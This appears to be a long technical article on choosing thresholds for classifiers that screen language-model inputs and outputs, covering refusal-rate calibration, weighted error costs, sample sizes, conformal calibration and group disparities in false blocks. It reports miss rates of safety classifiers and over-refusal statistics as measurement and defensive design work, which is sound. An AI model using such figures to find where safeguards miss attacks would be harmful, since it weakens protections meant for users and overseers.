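Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set the threshold this way for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calibrated them to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. In effect, this means sorting the conversations by score and putting the threshold where one in a thousand scores above it.

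Measuring the refusal rate doesn't require labeled conversations, because it counts correct and mistaken refusals together. In ordinary conversations, the refusal rate is nearly the same as the false block rate. Suppose one in 10,000 conversations should be refused, and the gate refuses 1,000 out of a million. Only 100 of the million should be refused, so between 900 and 1,000 of the refusals are mistaken, and the false block rate is between 0.09% and 0.1%.

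The 0.1% limit on refusals is based on how many are acceptable in a product. Cunningham and colleagues note that the previous system refused 0.38% of real traffic, which had limited its use. The 0.1% limit doesn't constrain the miss rate, so the team had to test that separately by paying people to attack the system.

In a later version, a classifier that uses little compute checks every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. The team calibrated the second classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat when used alone. They chose the first classifier's threshold for recall instead, so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's earlier tests. A false alarm from the first classifier only sends the conversation to the second, which takes computing time but doesn't show the user a refusal.

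### Fixing the precision

A precision target, such as the 98% that Challa and colleagues used, does not limit the miss rate. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) gives a parallel case from medicine. Healthy people can make up a small share of those a screening test labels ill, even when the test labels a large share of all healthy people ill. If 99% of a generator's outputs are safe, a gate that accepts everything has 99% precision and a 100% miss rate.

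Franc and colleagues prove that setting a precision target and assigning a penalty to each rejection both lead to a gate that rejects every output whose risk of being bad exceeds some limit. The two methods can set very different limits. A precision target applies to the average accepted output, so a gate can meet it while accepting very risky outputs if it also accepts enough very safe ones.

Take 1,000 outputs, of which 970 have a 0.5% risk of being bad and 30 have a 50% risk. About 20 of the 1,000 will be bad, so a gate that accepts them all meets a 98% precision target. But with the values above and a fallback worth 0.6, showing the 30 risky outputs is worth −135 in total, while showing the fallback instead would be worth 18. A fixed precision target lets through more of the risky outputs when the generator's typical output is better. A developer who uses such a target should check whether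 the fallback would have been better than the riskiest outputs the gate accepts.

A precision target also fails when the base rate changes. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tests this on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, including some the assistant can't handle. When the share of those requests rose to 30%, precision at the old threshold fell to 75.3%. Adjusting for the new mix brought precision back to 93.5%, but the assistant then answered only 45.5% of requests.

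Even when the target is an error rate, the threshold that achieves it is specific to one classifier and one kind of text. In *Reading, Not Manipulating*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on the internal signals of two models that handle images and text, to catch unsafe requests before the models answered. A threshold of 0.4 for both led to false refusals of 5.5% of safe requests on Qwen3-VL and 12% on Kimi-VL. Keeping both rates to 5.5% or less would have required a different threshold for Kimi-VL. In *UniGuard* (2026), a guard decided a case only when its confidence was above a threshold, and otherwise passed it to a person or a stronger model. The threshold was meant to let the guard decide at least 80% of cases, but without extra training to calibrate its confidence, it decided only 34% to 42% on three unfamiliar benchmarks.

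A threshold that exactly meets a false positive limit on test data can slightly exceed it in use because of chance variation in the test sample. Bista and colleagues correct for this with conformal calibration, which ranks the scores of legitimate examples and leaves a margin that depends on how many there are. In their phishing test, with 2% of emails malicious, this prevented unnecessary reviews of 25 legitimate emails per 10,000 (95% confidence interval 10 to 43). The method does not improve the classifier's ability to recognise phishing, and it controls the false positive rate only if new emails resemble the ones used for calibration.

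If the classifier's scores for the two classes overlap too much, no single threshold can guarantee low rates for both errors. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* uses two thresholds and leaves the cases between them undecided. On data about criminal reoffending, the method limited both error rates to 25% among the cases it decided. In a text system, the undecided outputs would have to go to a person, a second classifier or the fallback, so the number of them also matters when choosing the thresholds.

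### Weighting the errors

A weighted sum lets a developer count several kinds of error at once. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used one at Google DeepMind for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes screen what users ask, before Gemini answers, but the problem of choosing a threshold is the same as for an output gate. The team chose the threshold that minimised the weighted average

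Σ *wᵢeᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*

where each *eᵢ* is the error rate on one dataset and *wᵢ* is its weight.

| Kind of error | Weight |
|---|---|
| False alarm on ordinary traffic | 50 |
| Missed attack | 5 |
| False alarm on a harmless security question | 2 |

The weight of 2 had no effect on the threshold because the data used to choose the threshold contained only ordinary requests and short attacks, with no harmless security questions, such as how a well-known data breach happened. The threshold therefore minimised 50 times the false alarm rate plus 5 times the miss rate. Harmless security questions counted only when the team compared finished probes on the test data. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of the short harmless security questions, about ten times its rate on short ordinary requests.

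At first sight, the weights make a false alarm ten times as serious as a missed attack. But they multiply rates, and the two rates apply to groups of very different sizes. If a share *u* of requests are attacks, a one-point rise in the miss rate affects *u* × 1% of all requests, while a one-point rise in the false alarm rate affects (1 − *u*) × 1%. The weights are therefore right if

harm of a missed attack / harm of a false alarm = (5 / 50) × (1 − *u*) / *u*

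| Share of requests that are attacks | Harm of one missed attack, counted in false alarms |
|---|---|
| 1 in 11 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |

Under the same weights, a missed attack can therefore count as no worse than a false alarm, or as a thousand times worse. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights partly on the grounds that attacks are rare. They write that "true negatives are very rare", which must be a slip, since most requests are harmless. Their other reason is that they almost never want to flag an ordinary request but can accept occasionally flagging a harmless security question.

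The gap between the weights of 50 and 2 mixes frequency and harm in the same way. If harmless security questions are one twenty-fifth as common as ordinary requests, the weights imply that a false alarm is equally bad for both groups of users. In a product for security professionals, where such questions might make up half the traffic, the same weights would imply that a false alarm on a security question is one twenty-fifth as harmful as one on an ordinary request. A developer who copies the weights is therefore also assuming the mix of traffic they were meant for.

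The team chose the weight of 5 by trial. They started with 1, which gave fewer false alarms but extremely high miss rates, and then raised it. For the type of probe they selected, going from 1 to 5 increased the false alarm rate on short ordinary requests from 0.21% to 0.7% and cut the share of short attacks missed from 16.7% to 8.6%. Part of the difference may come from the training run, because the team trained each probe 100 times and kept the version with the lowest weighted error.

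In a million requests with 100 attacks, that change would catch about 8 more attacks and cause about 4,900 more false alarms, or roughly 600 for each extra attack caught. Weights are easier to check when the developer converts them into numbers like these for the expected traffic, because anyone can judge whether the extra false alarms are acceptable, which is hard to do with "5 instead of 1".

Kramár and colleagues also tried strict limits on the false alarm rate but found the results confusing because they jumped suddenly at the limit. With a limit of 1%, for example, a probe at 0.99% passes and one at 1.01% fails. A weighted sum of the error rates changes smoothly, which helps when researchers compare hundreds of probes, but it lets a large improvement in one rate offset a rise in another that the service may be unable to tolerate.

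### How an average score can pick the wrong gate

A single score such as macro-F1, which Batra and colleagues used for their alarm gates, has its own built-in weights. A class's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores. The table compares the gate with the highest macro-F1 (the lenient gate) to the strict gate and to no gate, using the same values as before for good and bad outputs.

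| | No gate | Lenient gate | Strict gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 48.2 | 66.2 | 58.7 |
| Bad replies shown, of 102 | 102 | 67 | 6 |
| Good replies withheld, of 1,368 | 0 | 51 | 386 |
| Total value with a fallback worth 0.6 | 348 | 699 | 1,211 |
| Total value with a fallback worth −1 | 348 | 561 | 440 |

The strict gate is worth far more than the lenient one when the fallback is a reasonable template, even though its macro-F1 is 7.5 points lower. If the fallback is an annoying error message, the lenient gate is better. Each gate's macro-F1 is the same with either fallback because it doesn't measure the quality of the fallback or the harm a bad reply does.

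The strict gate shows about 61 fewer bad replies than the other gate and withholds about 335 more good ones, so it is the better choice if showing a bad reply does more than about 5.5 times as much harm as withholding a good one. The ratio is surely higher than that when a wrong confirmation makes someone miss a flight, but it may well be lower when the only fault is a slightly clumsy sentence.

Macro-F1 favours the lenient gate because the strict gate's errors lower the score more. The strict gate withholds 386 good replies, which lowers its recall of acceptable replies. As a result, only about a fifth of its rejections are right, which lowers the F1 score of the unacceptable class. The lenient gate shows 67 bad replies, which lowers its recall of unacceptable replies but barely affects the precision of what it accepts, because good replies are so numerous. If the test set had contained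 more bad replies, macro-F1 could have favoured the strict gate.

Two other alarm gates had the same macro-F1, 64.1, but made different errors. One showed about 58 bad replies and withheld about 115 good ones, while the other showed about 79 bad replies and withheld about 22 good ones. Current safety guards with similar scores can also differ in their errors. In tests by Lek and colleagues, LLaDA-Guard and WildGuard had almost the same average F1, 84.9 and 84.8. But WildGuard wrongly flagged 23% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito, while LLaDA-Guard flagged 12%.

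The alarm figures depend on the thresholds as much as on the classifiers. Batra and colleagues set each gate's threshold by cross-validation, apparently to maximise macro-F1, and published results for that threshold only. The classifiers had learned from different synthetic errors, so they may also rank replies differently. With a stricter threshold, the lenient gate's classifier might have blocked as many bad replies as the strict gate while withholding fewer good ones. The fair way to find out is to decide first how much each type of error matters or what limit applies, then set every classifier's threshold to match and compare the results, as Challa and colleagues did.

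## Measuring precision and recall at a strict threshold

To compare gates at a strict threshold, developers need to know each gate's error rate there, which is hard to measure because a strict gate accepts few bad outputs. If a tester reads 100 accepted outputs and finds nothing wrong, the gate may be nearly perfect, or one in 40 of the outputs it accepts may be bad, because a gate with that error rate would still produce a clean sample of 100 about 8% of the time.

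### How many labelled outputs a claim needs

Suppose that a share *q* of all accepted outputs is bad. The chance that a random sample of *n* accepted outputs contains no bad ones is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *q*, with 95% confidence, is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is roughly

*q* = 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A clean sample of 100 therefore shows only that precision is above about 97%. A claim of 98% precision needs 149 accepted outputs without a single bad one, and a claim of 99.9% needs 2,995. If the tester does find bad outputs, the sample has to be larger to support the same claim.

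| Bad outputs in the sample | Accepted outputs needed to show 98% precision | Accepted outputs needed to show 99.9% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 235 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 315 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 525 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 845 | 17,000 |

With the smallest samples, a gate will usually fail even if its true precision is above the threshold. A gate with a true precision of 99% has only a 22% chance of accepting 149 outputs without an error. To have an 80% chance of showing that this gate's precision is above 98%, the tester needs about 970 accepted outputs. To have the same chance of showing that a gate with 99.95% precision is above 99.9%, the tester needs about 19,400.

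By this standard, Challa and colleagues tested their weather filter on enough sentences. About 57 of the 2,844 sentences it accepted were bad, which gives a 95% confidence interval for its precision of 97.4% to 98.5%. The strict alarm gate that Batra and colleagues tested accepted about 6 of 102 bad replies, so its true miss rate could be anywhere from 2% to 12%.

Very low error rates are often based on one or two mistakes. The classifier in *TWGuard*, which detects unsafe prompts written in Taiwan, had a false positive rate of 0.2%. The test set had 532 safe prompts, so the classifier made only one mistake, and the 95% interval for the rate runs from one in 21,000 to one in 95. A version trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts made five mistakes. The paper describes the difference as a roughly fivefold reduction, but a difference of four prompts could easily be chance.

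### Testing on data that did not set the threshold

Suppose a developer scores 100 acceptable outputs for harm and sets the threshold just above the highest score. The gate's false block rate on those outputs is zero only because the developer chose the threshold that way. On average, about 1 in 101 new acceptable outputs will score higher than all 100. In 5% of cases, the false block rate on new outputs will be above 3%, which is the 3/*n* limit again.

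A precision target has the same problem. If the developer tries many thresholds and keeps the most lenient one that reaches 98% precision on the sample, the sample will tend to overestimate that threshold's precision. A second set of labelled outputs that wasn't used to choose the threshold gives an unbiased estimate. The sample sizes in the table apply to this second set.

### Sampling accepted and rejected outputs

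Labelling the accepted outputs measures precision but not recall, because recall also depends on how many good outputs the gate rejected. The example gate at the start accepted 635 of 1,000 outputs and rejected 365. A tester who knew only that 630 of the accepted outputs were good could say only that recall was between 63% and 100%. If the tester also labelled 200 of the rejected outputs, about 148 would be good. At that rate, the gate rejected about 270 good outputs in total, and its recall was about 70%.

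Recall can't be calculated from labels on rejected texts alone, because they don't show how many unsafe texts the classifier missed. *Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026), which introduces a Polish safety classifier, describes a test of this kind on a rival classifier, Sójka. Sójka's developers ran it on 3,000 prompts from real users. It flagged 2.83% of them, or about 85, and 77.7% of the flags were correct. With so few flags, the 95% interval for precision runs from about 67% to 86%. The developers did not report recall. The roughly 66 correct flags would give a recall of 66% if 100 of the 3,000 prompts were unsafe, but only 33% if 200 were.

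When harm is rare, a random sample of accepted outputs is unlikely to contain any. In the earlier example of a million outputs with 100 unsafe ones, the gate missed 10, which are among almost 999,000 accepted outputs. A random sample of 3,000 accepted outputs has about a 3% chance of including even one. Testers can instead sample more heavily from the outputs that the gate only just accepted, then give less weight to labels from outputs that were more likely to be picked. This works if most missed harm scores close to the threshold, but it does little to find harm that the gate scores as perfectly safe. Planting harmful examples avoids the shortage, as when Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack their system, but it measures the miss rate only for the kinds of harm that the testers thought of.

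### What wrong labels hide

If annotators wrongly mark 1% of good outputs as bad, a perfect gate appears to have 99% precision, and even a very large sample can't show 99.9%. A tester might reread only the apparent errors, which is quick because there are few of them, but this biases the estimate in the gate's favour. It corrects the labels of good outputs marked bad but misses bad outputs marked good.

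Wrong labels distort the results even more under a strict limit on false blocks. With 1,000 texts labelled safe, a limit of 1% allows ten false blocks. If ten of those texts are really unsafe, a perfect classifier will score them above all the others. Blocking them will count as ten false blocks, so the classifier will reach the limit without having made a mistake.

The labels in *TWGuard* could contain such mistakes. The team took safe examples from prompts that automated moderation tools had scored as low in toxicity, and people labelled only the more suspicious ones. An unsafe prompt that the tools missed would count as safe in the test. The team also dropped cases that fell outside its criteria or that annotators were unsure about. Of 2,009 posts selected from a Taiwanese forum, 1,589 received a final label, but a classifier in use would also have to decide on posts like the other fifth.

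Some apparent errors are disagreements about definitions. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models on HateCheck, a suite of 3,728 short test cases for hate speech detectors. All four had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on hateful and harmless cases) above 95%, but they were all wrong on the same case 9.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. These shared errors were concentrated in abuse aimed at individuals, where the models used a broader definition of hate speech than the benchmark's. A better classifier wouldn't remove these errors, and they may be a large share of those that remain at a strict threshold.

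### How reasoning raises accuracy but weakens a strict gate

One classifier can be more accurate than another at the default threshold but do worse at a strict one. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini and colleagues at Apple tested whether language models classify text better if they write out their reasoning before each verdict. The models judged whether texts were safe, using four sets of user prompts and five sets of model responses. They also detected hallucinations, which are answers that the retrieved documents do not support, using six sets of questions.

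The team tested five general models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1). It also tested models fine-tuned for the task, using Llama 3 8B for safety and two sizes of Lynx for hallucinations.

To get a score, the team supplied the opening of the verdict, read the model's probabilities for "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word, and rescaled them to add up to 1. In the reasoning condition, they did this after the model had finished reasoning.

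For the fine-tuned safety classifier, reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. At strict limits on false alarms, it caught far less unsafe text.

| Highest share of safe texts flagged | Unsafe text caught, answering directly | Unsafe text caught, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

The smaller hallucination detector, Lynx 8B, showed the same pattern. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 71.9% to 83.0% but lowered its recall at the 1% limit from 46.5% to 35.4%. At a 5% limit, recall was slightly higher with reasoning.

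The safety averages include prompts, which an output gate never classifies on their own. At the 1% limit, the direct classifier caught 42% to 63% of unsafe text on the four prompt sets. Of the five response sets, it caught 78% on XSTest but only 13% to 31% on the other four. An output gate built this way would therefore probably catch less unsafe text than the 40% average suggests.

The collapse happened because the safety classifier's scores were so extreme. With reasoning, most were below 0.1 or above 0.9, even for texts it got wrong. Without reasoning, more scores fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and the wrong verdicts had less extreme scores. To see why, the team stopped the reasoning after each word or part of a word and asked for a verdict. In one example, the probability the model gave that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The average probability across many false alarms also rose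 steadily during the reasoning.

Reasoning gives some safe texts scores as high as those of clearly unsafe ones. Many of the reasoning classifier's false alarms had near-certain scores. To limit false alarms to 1% of safe texts, the threshold has to be very close to 1, and most of the unsafe texts then score below it. Extreme scores would not lower recall if the texts stayed in the same order, because recall at the 1% limit depends only on that order.

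Reasoning helped where it produced few false alarms to begin with. On questions about Covid-19 research, QwQ-32B wrongly flagged only 2.4% of supported answers when it reasoned. Its recall at the 1% limit was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without it.

The team's main remedy was to run the model both ways and average the two scores. On the Covid-19 questions, this raised recall to 79.2%, above either method alone. The evidence is weaker for safety classification, where averaging beat direct answering at the 1% limit for three of the five general models, once by only 0.1 points, and did worse for the other two. Chegini and colleagues published combined scores only for models that were not fine-tuned for the task, so it is unclear how much averaging would help the classifier with the largest gap. Averaging also requires as much computing as running both methods.

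Two other changes were less effective. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised QwQ-32B's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1% on ToxicChat, but answering without reasoning still worked better overall. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked worse than reading it from the word probabilities. Average recall for QwQ-32B without reasoning fell from 30.6% to 10.0%, and on several datasets it was zero.

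### Limiting false blocks with conformal calibration

The conformal calibration that Bista and colleagues applied to email filters has four steps:

1. Freeze the classifier, so that nothing about its scores can change later.
2. Score *n* confirmed legitimate texts that played no part in training the classifier or choosing its settings.
3. For each new text, count how many of those *n* texts have an equal or higher score. Call this number *k* and calculate *p* = (1 + *k*) / (*n* + 1).
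4. Flag the text if *p* is no greater than the chosen limit on false alarms.

With 2,000 legitimate texts and a limit of 1%, the filter flags a new text only if at most 19 of them score as high or higher. A threshold set directly from the sample would allow 20. The difference of one accounts for the new text itself, and it matters more in small samples. With 98 legitimate texts, *p* can't fall below 1/99, so the filter can't flag anything at a 1% limit. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 legitimate texts, and a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999.

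The guarantee holds because a new legitimate text from the same source as the 2,000 is equally likely to take any place when all 2,001 are ranked by score. Its chance of being in the top 20 is 20/2,001, or just under 1%. Tied scores count against flagging, so they can only make false alarms rarer. The argument does not depend on how good the classifier is or whether its scores are calibrated probabilities. It does require the new text and the sample to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their statistical properties.

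The 1% limit holds on average across the samples a developer might have drawn. With 100 texts, the actual false alarm rate exceeds 1% in more than a third of samples. With 2,000, it usually lies between 0.6% and 1.5%. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate examples.

The test used 7,991 public emails, 3,911 of them legitimate, with a 1% limit. The alternative was a threshold chosen on a separate validation set. The classifiers were BERT, a small language model fine-tuned for the task, and Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were prompted to estimate the probability of phishing.

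| Classifier | False alarms, validation threshold | Recall, validation threshold | False alarms, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

All three stayed within the limit, but GPT-4o lost over a third of its recall. It gave only ten different scores, and the next more lenient threshold exceeded the limit. Bista and colleagues would reject it for this use. When they sampled three answers for each email and averaged the scores, the number of different scores rose to 105 and recall reached 73.2%, with false alarms at 0.5%.

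Chance can't explain why Claude's validation threshold produced four times the permitted false alarms, because the test included almost 4,000 legitimate emails. A more likely cause is tied scores, since a rule that flags the score at the cutoff flags every email that shares it. A threshold one step stricter would have fixed this without new theory, and Bista and colleagues accept that an ordinary threshold can match the conformal one exactly. Their method adds a rule for finding that threshold before any test labels are available.

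The guarantee weakens when the legitimate texts change. BERT, calibrated on legitimate emails from Enron, wrongly flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another collection. The way the sample is collected can also break exchangeability. If a developer samples only legitimate texts that an earlier gate accepted, the sample will lack the ones most likely to score high. The new threshold will be too strict, and the gate will block more legitimate texts than the limit allows.

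Conformal calibration on legitimate texts limits false blocks but doesn't guarantee a limit on misses. If almost no bad output should reach the user, it is more useful to apply the same steps to confirmed bad outputs, which limits the miss rate. A 2% limit, about the miss rate of the weather filter, would need at least 49 bad outputs from the generator, and several hundred would give a steadier result. The developer still has to combine the miss rate with the recall and the base rate to get the precision.

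### A benchmark without safe examples

Górski and colleagues' own classifier, Baszta, shows how a test set can give a useless gate a good score. Baszta flags Polish text for hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. Its main benchmark, Gadzi Język, contained 520 prompts, all of them harmful, and 505 involved crime.

The team first chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 scores on part of this benchmark. Almost none of the examples were free of crime, so a low threshold for crime could add few false positives, and the procedure selected 0.025. The procedure also rescaled the scores, which raised the estimated probability of crime in a typical safe text from about 4% to about 30%. At these settings, Baszta flagged every safe text for crime.

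This was not visible in its score. Its micro-F1, which pools the decisions for all five categories, was 0.929 on the benchmark's test set. A rule that always answers only "crime" scored 0.910. Sójka, with thresholds tuned on the same data, scored slightly lower than the rule, at 0.903.

Górski and colleagues then refitted the same model's thresholds on a mixed collection in which 1,741 of 4,522 texts were safe. The share of safe texts flagged fell from 100% to 5.5%, and macro-F1 on Gadzi Język dropped from 0.700 to 0.496. Much of the earlier score had therefore come from thresholds that were unusable because they flagged every safe text.

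When both classifiers had tuned thresholds, Sójka scored a higher macro-F1 on the benchmark than Baszta, 0.782 to 0.712. An earlier comparison had Baszta ahead, 0.699 to 0.619, but only Baszta had tuned thresholds. Sójka's lead is uncertain, partly because the benchmark has only four examples of vulgarity, and that category counts for a fifth of the score. The team discarded an F1 of 0.997 for detecting unsafe text on another benchmark after finding that 899 of the 900 test texts were in Baszta's training data.

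A test set that includes safe examples can still give a misleading false-positive rate, because the rate depends on which safe examples it contains. The 5.5% comes from about 870 safe texts, so sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 4% and 7%. But with the same thresholds, Baszta flagged 10.2% of the harmless texts in a cyberbullying benchmark and 85.5% of the posts that moderators had left up on a Polish social network, many of them full of profanity.

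*PGuard* (2026) reports that versions of its classifier blocked 3.7% to 5.1% of ordinary harmless queries on average, but 6.1% to 15.4% of harmless queries from benchmarks designed to provoke false alarms. They also blocked 2.3% to 2.8% of ordinary harmless responses, which is the more relevant figure for an output gate. The harder benchmarks are useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't predict how often the typical user will see a fallback.

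### Overall rates that hide differences between groups

If a gate blocks 1% of acceptable outputs for most users and 20% for a group that makes up 5% of traffic, its overall false block rate is just under 2%, which looks tolerable despite the high rate for that group.

In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) found gaps of this size in filters for image generators. They had a language model rewrite prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English, then compared how filters treated the versions. The table shows results for NSFW-T, an open-source filter, and OpenAI's moderation service.

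| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts caught by OpenAI's service |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 30.0% |
| African American | 32.4% | 26.9% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 28.2% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 29.8% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 25.4% |

When the team added random typos that changed the prompts' numerical representations by the same amount, false alarms hardly rose, so unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the NSFW-T results. OpenAI's service flagged at most 0.3% of harmless prompts in every variety, so a test of false alarms alone would have made it look fair, but it caught fewer harmful prompts in most of the dialects. A classifier the team trained only on standard American English had a mean accuracy of 95%, but was 68% accurate for the worst-served group.

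Changing the threshold may not close a gap between groups in how often their posts are wrongly flagged. *How AI Fails* (2025) compares a toxicity model's scores for posts in African American English and standard American English. At every threshold except the extremes, the model wrongly flagged more of the posts in African American English. A separate threshold for each dialect could equalise the two rates, but the system would then have to guess each writer's dialect.

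The subject of a text can matter as much as its dialect. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The services flagged too much content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and too many reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech. In the *TWGuard* tests, the stricter setting of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 of the 532 safe prompts, and 18 of those 21 were about politics.

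Wang and Song tested sentences that were identical except for the group they named, such as women, Muslims or immigrants. The differences in false alarms between groups largely disappeared, because those in the full test suite came mostly from reclaimed slurs, which the suite included only for some groups. The differences in misses remained. One model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, often because it treated them as personal dislike. Part of an apparent bias against a group may therefore come from which sentences the test contains, although the classifier still blocks people who use reclaimed slurs.

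Most of this evidence concerns text written by people, and the gaps may differ in size for a classifier that screens model output. Language models usually answer in standard language, which should reduce the effect of dialect. The risk remains when the model answers in the user's dialect, discusses a minority group, or quotes a slur to explain it.

Comparisons between groups also need large samples. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, warn that small tests overstate the gap between the best- and worst-served languages, even when a system serves all of them equally. Suppose a system wrongly blocks 5% of acceptable texts in each of eleven languages, and the tester has 200 such texts per language. Chance alone will then produce a gap of about five points between the highest and lowest measured rates. Sabadin and colleagues also found that the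 language a system understands worst can look the most fairly treated if the tester counts only wrongful blocks.

The 3/*n* rule therefore applies to each group separately. To show that the false block rate is below 1% for each of ten groups, a tester needs about 300 acceptable outputs from every group with no false blocks, or 3,000 in all. A random sample of 3,000 from ordinary traffic would contain only about 30 from a group that makes up 1% of users. If none of those 30 were falsely blocked, the tester could conclude only that the group's rate is below about 10%.

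## Training the gate on the errors its generator makes

A classifier learns to recognize bad text from labelled examples. Training adjusts its weights to raise the score for patterns common in the good examples and lower it for patterns common in the bad ones. If a certain mistake never appears in the examples, training doesn't teach the classifier to penalize it, and the score of a sentence with that mistake depends on whatever else the sentence contains. A gate can therefore let through an error that any reader would notice, such as a word repeated for no reason, if its training data contained only other kinds of errors.

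### Essays by students, weather reports by machines

Labelling 33,000 weather responses takes a lot of work, and Challa and colleagues checked whether they could have used existing data instead. They took NUCLE, a corpus of essays by students learning English in which annotators had corrected each mistake. They used the sentences with mistakes as bad examples and the corrected versions as good ones, which gave them about 75,000 sentences.

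The team also read about 200 of the machine-written weather reports. The most common mistakes were repeated words, as in "with cloudy skies with snow showers", and missing words, as in "a temperature of 3 celsius". NUCLE's error categories cover neither mistake. The table shows how the convolutional network performed with different training data.

| Training data | Test data | Recall | Precision |
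|---|---|---|---|
| Essays | Essays | 62.4% | 98% |
| Essays | Weather | 80% | 56.8% |
| Essays and weather | Weather | 52.5% | 98% |
| Weather | Weather | 71.9% | 98% |

The network trained on essays worked well on essays and was useless on weather reports. About 57.8% of the weather test responses were grammatical, so a gate that accepted everything would have had slightly higher precision. The figures imply that the network accepted 80% of the good responses and about 83% of the bad ones. (The paper describes 56.8% as the highest precision this network reached, but the true maximum must be at least the 57.8% that comes from accepting everything.)

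A stronger grammar model did only a little better. Challa and colleagues used a 2018 correction model by Chollampatt and Ng that had the best results on a standard test of essay correction. They counted a response as grammatical if the model left it unchanged. Its recall was 75% and its precision 64%, so it accepted about 58% of the bad responses. It corrected "will includes", the sort of mistake a student makes, but missed "1 degrees" and the repeated "with".

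Adding the NUCLE essays to the weather data lowered recall at 98% precision from 71.9% to 52.5%. The paper gives no reason. One possible cause is that NUCLE has almost four times as many sentences as the weather training set, so the network may have learned mostly about mistakes that the generators don't make.

Training data on the right subject can still contain the errors a classifier is meant to catch. The team's other classifier, built from decision trees, relied on a language model trained on human-written weather reports. Some of those reports contained "1 degrees", so the language model scored the phrase as normal and the classifier missed it. The convolutional network, which was trained on labelled machine output, caught the error.

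### Why recall ranged from 9.8% to 96.8%

The weather gate's overall recall is 72.8%, but recall differs greatly between the four generators. Three are neural networks. SC-LSTM Lex generates the weather words itself, SC-LSTM Delex generates sentences with slots for all the data, and Gen LSTM has a simpler design. The fourth is a retrieval system. The table gives each generator's recall at 98% precision.

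| Generator | Share of test responses that are good | Recall, gate trained on all four generators | Recall, gate trained on this generator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-LSTM Lex | 69.3% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
| Gen LSTM | 69.4% | 95.5% | 92.2% |
| SC-LSTM Delex | 36.5% | 25.2% | did not reach 98% precision |
| Retrieval | 37.2% | 9.8% | 23.2% |

Part of the difference comes from the base rate. A precision of 98% means 49 good responses for every bad one. For the better generators, 69% of responses are good before the gate, so the odds start at about 2.3 to 1 and the gate has to accept good responses at 22 times the rate at which it accepts bad ones. For the worse generators, 37% are good, so the odds start at about 0.6 to 1 and the ratio has to be about 84. At 90% recall, the gate can therefore accept at most 4.1% of the bad responses from the better generators and 1.1% of those from the worse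 ones.

The base rate would therefore be a problem even if every generator made the same mistakes. On SC-LSTM Lex, the gate had a miss rate of about 4.5%. If it had had the same error rates on the retrieval generator's output, its precision would have been about 93%. Reaching 98% would have required a stricter threshold, which would have lowered recall, but the published figures don't show by how much.

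The kind of error matters too. The retrieval row shows this with the base rate held constant, because both of its recall figures come from the same test responses. Recall more than doubled when the gate was trained only on retrieval examples, even though this left a fifth of the training data. Retrieved reports contain mistakes made by the people who wrote them and by the software that filled in the values, such as misspellings and "June 02th". The neural networks often repeat "with" when they fit everything into one sentence, but retrieved reports rarely do. The networks share many of their mistakes, and each of them did better when the gate was trained on examples from all four generators. SC-LSTM Delex had only about 3,200 training examples, and a gate trained on those alone reached at most 80% precision, at 45.9% recall.

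The retrieval figures depend on very few sentences. A recall of 9.8% means 48 good responses, and 98% precision allows only one bad one, so the result depends on where two or three bad sentences rank. Still, the decision-tree classifier shows the same pattern, reaching 98% precision on retrieved reports only after training on them alone.

These results also support using a separate threshold for each generator. If each generator's output had to meet the 98% target separately, the gate would keep about 78% of all good responses, compared with 72.8% under one shared threshold. Nearly all the responses it kept would come from the two better generators. It would keep only about 143 of the 870 good responses from SC-LSTM Delex and retrieval, so a developer would lose little by switching those two off until the gate has better training data for them.

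### Making errors by editing good sentences

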